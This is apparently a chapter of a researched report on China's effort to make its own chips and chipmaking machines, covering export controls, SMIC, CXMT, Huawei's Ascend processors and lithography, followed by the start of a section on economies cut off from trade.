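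The skills that East Germany built up outlasted the state. Hundreds of technology firms have since settled between Dresden and Chemnitz, and *Made in GDR* (Park, 2019) traces this to a 1986 Politburo decision. Their arrival suggests that a shortage of capable people was not the main obstacle, though they came only after the planning system and the embargo had ended.

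## China's drive to make its own chips

China's chip companies entered the industry much as Samsung had, with foreign machines and help, but their government also wanted them to supply most of the chips the country used. In 2019 the United States began to withdraw the foreign help. By late 2026 China was making older kinds of chip in huge numbers and at a profit, and its largest memory maker ranked fourth in the world. China's best AI processors were about four years behind Nvidia's, and many of them still contained foreign parts.

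### Targets and results

In June 2014 China's cabinet published guidelines that called for large-scale production of 14-nanometre chips by 2020 and world-class technology in the main branches of the industry by 2030. The nanometre figure now labels a generation of manufacturing process, and a smaller number means denser circuits. SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), began selling 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, on time but in small volumes.

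Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and key materials by 2025. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the figure to chips specifically, as most accounts do, and puts the result for 2025 at about 30%.

Newer targets are just as ambitious. Thirteen company executives have proposed 80% self-sufficiency by 2030, according to a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the electronics company Huawei, wants roughly 70% by 2028, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast of 66% by 2035 for advanced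 chips alone.

| Target or forecast | Whose | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% by 2025 | Made in China 2025 | About 30% in 2025 |
| 70% by 2028 | Ren Zhengfei | None on the same basis |
| 80% by 2030 | 13 chip executives | 33% in 2024 |
| 66% of advanced chips by 2035 | Forecast reported by Li | None on the same basis |

The rate may not have fallen between 2024 and 2025. Nikkei's 33% is the share of supply from Chinese companies, while CSIS counts chips produced in China, which could include those from foreign-owned plants. Nikkei's figure is also hard to compare with the 6.6% that IC Insights calculated for Chinese firms in 2021. A fivefold rise in three years is implausible, so Nikkei may be counting chips that Chinese firms design and Taiwanese factories make.

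The growth looks more impressive when measured in chips instead of money, but that count gives a chip in a washing machine the same weight as an AI processor. *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese output rose from 108.72 billion chips in 2015 to 484.28 billion in 2025.

### Money announced and money spent

The central government's main instrument is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its three phases raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. *Semiconductors*, by the German research institute MERICS, says more than 686 billion yuan (€87.5 billion) has been invested, but that figure is almost exactly the sum of the three phases, so it is better read as the capital raised. American Affairs reports that the third phase has paid out its money slowly, so actual spending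 must be lower. Because the fund buys shares, it may also recover some of what it spends.

CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion for all public funding since 2014. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised $52.7 billion. The Big Fund's capital is worth roughly $95 billion, so even if it had spent all of it, more than a third of the $150 billion would have to come from other sources, such as local governments. In late 2025 the central government launched another fund, which may eventually raise 1 trillion yuan but will spread the money over fifteen to twenty years and several industries.

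Private investors have also become more important. Three designers of AI processors, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren, listed their shares in late 2025 and early 2026, and the memory maker CXMT followed in July 2026. *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, puts CXMT's market value that August at 3.68 trillion yuan, more than five times the Big Fund's capital. But that figure is what investors thought the company was worth, and only a small part of it was new money for building factories.

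### Failed projects and corruption

Some of the money produced no chips. In 2017 a new company in Wuhan, Hongxin, promised a 128-billion-yuan plant for 14- and 7-nanometre chips, with local government backing. It hired a former senior executive of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry. By the end of 2019 it had reportedly spent about 15 billion yuan. It then ran short of funds and pledged its most advanced lithography machine, still unused, as security for a bank loan. The local government took the company over in 2020 and closed it the next year. The American foundry GlobalFoundries announced a $10 billion project with the city of Chengdu in 2017 but never began production there.

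Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that owned much of the memory maker YMTC, borrowed heavily to buy other companies and defaulted on its bonds in 2020, though YMTC survived. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund, and several of its managers. In 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. American Affairs blames such scandals for delaying the Big Fund's third phase, because the government first reorganised supervision and officials then became cautious about approving payments.

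### The American controls in order

The United States started with one company and later extended its export controls to the whole country.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to Huawei |
| May 2020 | Foreign factories that use American technology need a licence to make Huawei's chips |
| December 2020 | Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to SMIC |
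| October 2022 | Limits on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools cover all of China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover weaker AI chips that Nvidia had designed to comply |
| December 2024 | Limits cover high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | New licence rules aim to stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad |

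The 2020 rule had the most immediate effect. Huawei, which had been one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its 5-nanometre process, lost access to TSMC late that year. It had no new high-end phone processor of its own until 2023, when SMIC made one.

The 2026 relaxation didn't last long. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then withheld permission for large-scale imports. In November, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them. The company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter.

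The November rule requires a licence to ship AI chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power in data centres. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that the rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC.

### SMIC's most advanced process

SMIC calls its best process N+3. Some reports describe it as a 5-nanometre process, but Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, class it as the third version of SMIC's 7-nanometre process. They cut open two phone chips and measured their circuits under an electron microscope. One was Huawei's Kirin 9030, made with N+3, and the other was a cheaper chip that TSMC had made with N6, a process several generations old. SMIC's process fits 113.4 million transistors in a square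 millimetre, and TSMC's fits 107.7 million.

SMIC reached this density without EUV, the most advanced form of lithography, whose machines it cannot buy. It uses older machines and extra processing steps to turn each printed line into four in the finest layer of wiring. TSMC only has to turn each line into two in the layers that Ahmad and Wagner compared. The extra steps raise costs and create more chances for error.

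The chip also performs much worse than current rivals. A low-power core in an Apple processor is 20% faster at whole-number calculations than the Kirin's fastest core and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Apple's chip has a better design and is made with a newer TSMC process, and the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to each.

SMIC keeps its yield on AI processors secret, and nobody outside the company has published a measurement. American Affairs calls yields low and inconsistent, and cites an analyst, TP Huang, who assumes 30 good dies (pieces of silicon cut from the wafer) per wafer. About 80 of the dies that Huawei used in its best 2025 processor would fit on a wafer, so Huang's assumption implies a yield of just under 40%.

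Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. The research group Epoch AI reports that each processor still has two main dies, but each die now covers about 400 square millimetres instead of 665. The yield formula from the chapter on memory chips shows why this helps. With 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, a figure invented for this example, the yield would be 26% for the old die and 45% for the new one. A wafer would give about 21 good large dies or 64 good small ones, so the total area of good silicon would rise by about 80%. But each processor has less silicon to calculate with.

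Output is less secret, but estimates of it are still rough. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough lithography machines for about 70,000, and that plants run by Huawei and another foundry, Hua Hong, could bring the national total close to 100,000 by the end of 2026. SMIC is licensing its advanced processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to.

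At Huang's 30 good dies per wafer, 100,000 wafers would yield 3 million dies. Those wafers are a little over a month of output at the higher estimate of national capacity, so Huawei should have enough for its AI processors even at poor yields. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a shortage among competing designers. According to American Affairs, SMIC reserves most of its advanced capacity for Huawei, which also needs chips for its phones and servers.

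Most of SMIC's business is in older processes. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) finds that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity and raised prices in the first half of 2026, largely because Chinese customers were buying from them. In the third quarter, SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China, according to company figures in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article.

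### Memory: CXMT and YMTC

The market research firm Counterpoint put CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue at 9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29% and the American company Micron 21%. Small changes in these figures mean little, since press reports of Counterpoint's estimates for the second quarter gave CXMT's share as 7% when published in August and 10% when published in November.

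CXMT's technology is closer to the frontier than SMIC's. Ahmad and Wagner found both Samsung and CXMT memory in phones with the Kirin 9030. The CXMT chips were made with a process about one generation older than that of the Samsung chips, which had been in mass production since 2022. In September 2026 CXMT said it had begun mass production with a newer process, but companies do not disclose yields in such announcements.

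AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several DRAM dies stacked and wired together vertically. A fault in one die or connection can spoil the whole stack, so a yield that is acceptable for ordinary memory may be too low for HBM. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM about two generations behind the best. CXMT was making very little HBM at the start of 2026, and it has been unable to buy American tools since January 2025.

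YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In 2022 it was among the first companies to sell flash chips with more than 200 layers. Later that year the United States cut off its supply of American tools and servicing for the ones it already had. YMTC has kept producing and plans to enter DRAM. American Affairs expects it to spend 2026 learning the process rather than selling HBM in volume.

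### Huawei's Ascend processors

Huawei's Ascend line is China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI processors. Epoch AI finds that the newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and about a seventh as much as Nvidia's current B300. The gap is smaller per dollar. If the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips have equal memory bandwidth per dollar.

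Huawei also makes fewer processors than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. It puts the total theoretical computing power of Huawei's processors at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The gap in practice is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend processors with help from Huawei's engineers, then went back to Nvidia.

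Even these numbers overstate what China can make by itself. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had gotten around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies made at TSMC. Chinese companies also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 2026 output by memory source shows how much Huawei still relies on foreign supplies.

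| Processor | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower type, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the processors therefore depend on foreign memory, and another half use a slower kind instead. The stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Tenfold growth in Huawei's production would not close the gap, because Nvidia is expanding too and its processors are improving faster.

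Huawei is trying to compensate by connecting more processors. It plans systems of 8,192, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Such a system may do well on work that engineers can divide into fairly independent pieces, but Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how quickly distant processors can exchange data. The company has also brought forward its next processor by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). If it keeps to that date, Epoch AI's estimate of a three- to four-year lag may be slightly too long.

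### Did the controls slow China or help it?

CSIS argues that the main effect of the controls was to give Chinese suppliers the customers they had lacked. For decades officials had urged companies to buy domestic chips, but the companies mostly preferred better foreign ones. Once they feared losing their foreign suppliers, they had a reason of their own to switch. American Affairs goes further and calls the American strategy a failure.

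SMIC's full factories support the argument about customers, but some of the other evidence is weak. CSIS says Chinese chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the controls, yet the nationwide controls came only in October, so most of the fall must have had other causes. It also cites a TrendForce projection that domestic firms would take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Their share can rise just because Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more processors.

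The evidence that the controls slowed China is stronger at the frontier. In 2020 Huawei was selling phones with chips from the world's best factory. Six years later its chips were about as dense as that factory's 2020 chips, and they cost more. The shortage of HBM for AI processors is a direct result of the controls and the difficulty of replacing what they cut off. The chips Huawei can get have fallen behind the best available, while SMIC has gained orders and experience it probably would not have had if Huawei had stayed with TSMC.

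Export controls are no longer the only protection for China's chipmakers. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) reports that Beijing is also pressing AI companies directly to buy domestic processors. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for 2026. Beijing was willing to delay that much computing power during a shortage. Brazil made its computer buyers accept a similar sacrifice in the 1980s, though it had no reason to think that its suppliers would stop selling.

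If people restricted what they supply to AI agents, the agents might react the same way. They would have less to work with at first, but a stronger reason to pay for substitutes they would otherwise have found too expensive.

### Years and money by type of chip

Neither the Big Fund nor CSIS's $150 billion estimate is broken down by type of chip. The closest substitutes are the budgets companies announced for their first big plants, which may differ from what they spent.

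| Type of chip | Company and start | First sales | Announced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors for other firms | SMIC's Shanghai subsidiary, 2016 | 14 nm in 2019, 7 nm in 2022 | $10 billion |
| DRAM | CXMT, 2016 | 2019 | 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) |
| Flash memory | YMTC, 2016 | 2018 | $24 billion |
| AI processors, design only | Huawei, first Ascend announced in 2018 | 2019 | Not published |

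Each company had a product within about three years, but catching up has taken far longer. Samsung, which could buy the same machines as its rivals, needed nine years to reach the frontier in DRAM. After ten years, CXMT is still behind in ordinary memory and further behind in HBM.

Money has become less of a constraint for CXMT. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) reports that CXMT made a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about half the announced budget of its original plant. But Counterpoint attributes the memory boom mainly to higher prices. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory sold grew only about 4%. Such a boom can end quickly, as Samsung found in 1985.

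## China's drive to make its own chipmaking machines

China's chipmakers have the money for new factories, but foreign companies still make most of the machines inside them. Even if China makes its own chips, it still depends on toolmakers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and on those toolmakers' suppliers of lenses, lasers and spare parts. The government is now trying to replace the imported machines too. Chinese toolmakers have won customers quickly in most types of equipment, but in lithography they are roughly where the Dutch company ASML was in the 2000s.

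### What the machines do

For each layer of a circuit, a chip factory uses several types of machine in turn:

1. A deposition machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that light alters.
3. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the photoresist, and a developing fluid washes part of it away.
4. An etching machine removes the film wherever photoresist no longer covers it.
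5. A cleaning machine strips off the remaining photoresist.
6. An inspection machine measures the result and looks for defects.

According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, lithography accounted for nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024. A chip factory needs every type of machine, so a country that makes excellent etching machines but no lithography machines still can't make a chip by itself.

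### How much of the equipment is Chinese

The Chinese-made share of equipment rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to the China Semiconductor Industry Association, cited in TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). The table's cleaning figure is an analysts' estimate from Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025).

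| Type of equipment | Chinese-made share, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | About 50% |
| Etching | Over 40% |
| Deposition | Over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |
| All types | 35% |

Press accounts disagree about what the 35% measures. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, calls it a share of the machines in factories, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) calls it a share of purchases. Suppose that factories had 1,000 machines at the end of 2024, a quarter of them Chinese, and added 200 in 2025. The installed share would reach 35% only if 170 of the new machines, or 85%, were Chinese. Chinese toolmakers were winning a far smaller share of orders than that, so the figure almost certainly describes purchases. Only about 10% of purchases were Chinese three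 years earlier, so the installed share must be well below 35%.

The 18% for lithography is probably a share of machines rather than of spending. Reuters found 421 orders in 2025 from state-affiliated bodies for Chinese lithography machines and parts, worth about 850 million yuan (roughly $120 million) in total. That is little more than 1% of the $10.45 billion that China spent on ASML's tools the year before. Public records miss some orders, but the average order of 2 million yuan is far too small for an advanced machine. Tom's Hardware adds that most of the 18% is equipment for older chips or for packaging, where factories enclose and connect finished chips.

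### The rule that half must be Chinese

In late 2025, Chinese officials were telling chipmakers seeking approval to build or expand a plant that at least half of its equipment had to come from Chinese firms. The government has not published the rule. According to Reuters, officials usually reject applications that fall short but are more lenient about advanced production lines, which need some machines that Chinese firms don't yet make. One of its sources said the eventual aim is 100%.

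The rule covers only new capacity, so it slowly changes the mix of machines in factories. If a factory has 1,000 machines, 100 of them Chinese, and adds 200 under the rule, its Chinese share rises from 10% to 17%. The government also wants 70% of equipment for older manufacturing processes to be Chinese by 2027, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026). Like the rule, this target must refer to new purchases, not all installed machines, to be achievable. The memory maker YMTC also has a 70% target, but Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, notes that its advanced chips still depend on foreign machines.

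Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC and CXMT kept using Chinese machines even though both lost a significant share of their working chips as a result. They also give Chinese toolmakers the settings and production data from their foreign machines, which helps the toolmakers tune their own equipment. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that before the American restrictions, factories such as SMIC would not really give Chinese firms a chance. Naura's etchers now work on 14-nanometre lines, and SMIC is testing them at 7 nanometres. Naura has also learned to make a part that holds the wafer in place inside American etching machines, which their maker can no longer service.

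Sales to chipmakers that are free to buy elsewhere are a better test of the machines' quality. TSMC, which can buy from any toolmaker, has begun trying out an etcher from the Chinese company AMEC on its advanced production lines. No Chinese lithography machine has come close to a trial like this.

### Why lithography is harder

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light and on how well its optics gather that light. Engineers write this as

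half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics collect and focus light. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The table uses that limit, which factories approach but don't reach.

| Type of machine | Wavelength, nm | NA | Smallest half-pitch, nm |
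|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV (deep ultraviolet) | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |
| High-NA EUV, the newest type | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6 |

An immersion machine has a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA). It is the best type Chinese factories have.

### Printing finer lines by repeated exposure

The most tightly spaced wiring in a 7-nanometre process has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, too fine for an immersion machine to print in a single exposure. One solution is to print every second line, etch the pattern, coat the wafer again and print the missing lines in the gaps. The second exposure has to line up precisely with the first. Tom's Hardware gives the alignment error of ASML's best immersion machines as 2.5 nanometres.

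Another method starts with one set of printed lines. The factory deposits a film on both sides of each line and then etches away the line, leaving two thinner lines in its place. Doing this twice gives four. This method avoids some of the alignment problem, though the factory still needs extra exposures to cut the lines to length. It also moves much of the work from lithography to deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are stronger.

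Both methods take time. ASML's fastest immersion machine can expose 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needs four exposures, the machine finishes that layer on only about 82 wafers an hour, so a factory needs four machines to match the output of one machine that exposes each wafer once.

Each extra step can also ruin chips. If a chip had ten very fine layers, and each exposure, with its etching and cleaning, spoiled 1% of the chips, about 90% would survive with one exposure per layer and about 67% with four. SMIC can accept such losses because its customers have few alternatives.

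### SMEE and the first Chinese immersion machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, or SMEE, has been trying to build lithography machines since 2002. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* describes two of its machines. One used an older kind of DUV light and earned about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. SMEE built a prototype of the other, a better machine for 90-nanometre chips, in 2011 but has sold very few. Tom's Hardware describes that model as in mass production by May 2025, though this doesn't show that factories rely on it. One toolmaking executive told Nikkei Asia of seeing an SMEE machine that still did not work properly after a year in a customer's factory.

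SMEE's more successful machines were for packaging, a business it spun off in 2025. Its immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips has been close to completion for years. A shareholder announced it in December 2023 and quickly deleted the post. In 2026 SMEE said the machine was in the final stage of customer testing.

In November 2026 SMEE claimed that Chinese firms supply more than 90% of the key components in its machines for printing circuits on wafers, and that these machines were moving into volume production (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). That figure depends on what SMEE counts as a key component, and 90% of a 90-nanometre machine would be a much smaller achievement than 90% of an immersion machine. A lens that only one company can make also counts the same as a part that dozens can make, so if the lens is in the other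 10%, a foreign government could still stop production.

A newer state-owned company, Aishengna, may have moved ahead of SMEE after absorbing teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. Aishengna began producing immersion machines in 2026 and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) gives a higher target of 12 machines by the end of 2026 for Yuliangsheng, but the two plans may overlap. ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion machines a year.

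The Chinese machines still contain foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng uses lenses from Zeiss, a German optics company that says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may come from second-hand dealers. If so, the number of old machines available to strip for parts would limit how many new ones Yuliangsheng could build. Tom's Hardware reports that delays in critical parts, many of them from Japan, have held output in 2026 to about five machines.

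Huawei has been coordinating the effort, investing in makers of lenses and light sources and helping to get the finished machines into factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thinks the industry lacked a company that could do this. A prototype achieves little until thousands of suppliers and customers commit to it at the same time. TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030?* (2026) reports that several executives and academics in the Chinese industry made a similar complaint in early 2026, calling the chip industry "small, fragmented and weak", with more than 180 companies making wafer-processing equipment.

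### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine makes its light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. This turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000°C, and the plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

The best mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light. After ten mirrors, less than 3% is left, so the light source must be very powerful. The mirrors must also be extremely smooth, and Zeiss takes months to make one. The wafer sits on a stage that moves it under the light. According to Nikkei Asia, the stage in ASML's newest machine positions the wafer to within a nanometre and checks its position 20,000 times a second.

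### The prototype in Shenzhen

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had worked out how to build it by studying the company's machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

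The builders took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. They also used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The Chinese team failed to match that size, then made their machine many times larger to get more power, so it fills nearly a whole factory floor. Its main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

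The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the machine had still not exposed a wafer.

Two months later Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled a separate EUV light source. Its output is 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, and the sources in ASML's production machines produce about 600. All else being equal, a machine with the 15-watt source would take forty times as long as ASML's to expose a wafer.

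Langdao Silex claims that 90% of its components are Chinese and promises a commercial product in three to five years. But experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, points out that a South Korean company could also boast of printing a pattern with its own EUV source, and that this would mean little for commercial production. Another, Kim Hyung-joon, says that publicising prototypes helps state-backed projects attract funding.

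### How long ASML took

| Year | ASML's EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 1999 | ASML joins an American development consortium founded in 1997 |
| 2001 | First working prototype |
| 2006 | First demonstration machines go to customers |
| 2010 | First full prototype of a production machine |
| 2017 | First machine for high-volume production |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use the machines for commercial chips |
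| 2020 | TSMC begins making 5-nanometre chips with them |

ASML told Reuters that going from the first prototype of its EUV machine to commercial chips took nearly two decades and billions of euros. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company to keep the work going. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers. ASML bought the maker of its light source in 2013 and took nearly a quarter of Zeiss's lithography business in 2016. Zeiss says the optics for the newest machine alone took more than 10 million working hours.

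The AI Futures Project uses this history to forecast China's progress in two ways. The first starts from the date China's effort began and adds the time the world industry needed. The second matches China's best machine in 2025 to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML took to advance from that machine.

| Large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines | Counting from the start of the effort | Counting from the 2025 machine |
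|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7-nanometre chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5-nanometre chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These dates are consistent with the government's 2028 target, which is for a few working chips. ASML's demonstration machines also came 13 years before commercial production. The bank UBS, cited in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), also thinks Chinese EUV is unlikely within ten years. It expects China to build immersion machines in volume within two to five years, although that is easier than using them to make 7-nanometre chips in quantity. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic, predicting fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV ones by 2030.

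The two methods agree fairly well, but both rest on one company, ASML, which was inventing the technology that China is now copying. ASML spent time on xenon as the fuel for its light source before switching to tin, a mistake China can avoid. The Chinese state can also pay suppliers to develop parts without waiting for a business case. AI may speed up the software and simulation, though engineers will still have to test mirrors and materials physically.

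On the other hand, ASML started with suppliers that already led the world. Chinese firms make less than 1% of the photoresists that China uses for DUV lithography and have barely begun work on those for EUV. Comparing the Shenzhen prototype to an ASML machine of 2006 or 2008 may also overstate China's progress, because it credits China with parts that it cannot yet make. The late 2030s seem a reasonable central guess for EUV, but the date could be much earlier or later.

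### What recruited engineers can bring

Reuters's sources said building the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers. From 2019 China offered chip specialists abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Many of the Shenzhen project's recruits were Chinese-born and had recently retired from ASML. One was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Lin Nan, who had led ASML's work on light source technology, moved to a Shanghai institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months.

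Such people can pass on the tacit knowledge that drawings leave out. In chip production, for example, Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, raised the yield of SMIC's 14-nanometre process from 3% to 95% in less than a year. But he was using machines that other companies had already perfected.

An EUV machine draws on too many fields for one group of recruits to cover. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source often have no idea how the optics work. ASML's engineers may not know how Zeiss polishes the mirrors, either, which could be one reason optics remain the prototype's weak point. To gain all the necessary knowledge through hiring, China would have to recruit from many suppliers in several countries.

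The project is also trying to create this knowledge in-house. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera over each desk records their work, and those who succeed get a bonus. AI agents could also learn from such recordings, but watching someone reassemble a mirror mount would not teach them how to make the mirror.

### Will chips catch up before lithography?

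*China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) raises the possibility that Chinese chipmakers will not have to wait for Chinese lithography machines. They have not waited so far, since China made its 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML, as CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024 and can still buy some immersion models. By comparison, Aishengna plans to make 25 machines in 2026 and 2027 combined.

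So China could greatly increase its output of 7-nanometre chips, or make somewhat denser ones with the same machines, long before it has a good lithography machine of its own. Matching the best chips would be harder. TSMC already makes 2-nanometre chips with EUV, and each step towards that with DUV adds exposures, cost and defects. Yu's view is therefore more plausible for the number of advanced chips than for their quality.

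Chinese chipmakers still depend on keeping their foreign machines running. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would stop companies from servicing immersion lithography machines already installed at SMIC, CXMT and other Chinese chipmakers, and would press the Netherlands and Japan to impose the same ban. Chinese factories have been preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. If they lost ASML's help, even a Chinese machine comparable to an ASML model from 2008 would be useful, provided its makers could get the lenses.

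## Economies cut off suddenly: the United States in 1808, North Korea after 1991 and Russia after 2022

China could keep using imported machines while it learned to build its own. Other countries have lost their suppliers before they had a replacement. The United States cut itself off in December 1807, when Congress banned most foreign trade. North Korea lost its cheap Soviet oil around 1991, and Russian airlines lost Boeing and Airbus as suppliers in 2022. Economists' standard formula for what an economy loses when trade ends usually gives a few percent of income. That is roughly right for the United States in 1808 but badly wrong for North Korea.

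### A formula for the loss from ending trade

The formula comes from Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, who showed that several popular models of trade give the same answer. If a country stops trading completely, the share of its real income that it loses is

1 − λ^(1/θ)

where λ is the share of its spending that went on domestic goods before trade stopped. The trade elasticity, θ, measures how readily buyers switch suppliers. If θ is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of bringing goods in cuts spending on imports by about 5% relative to spending on domestic goods.

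If a country spends 80% of its money on domestic goods and θ is 5, then 0.8^(1/5) is about 0.956, so the country loses about 4% of its income. The result depends heavily on θ. With the same domestic share, the loss is 11% if θ is 2 and 36% if θ is 0.5.

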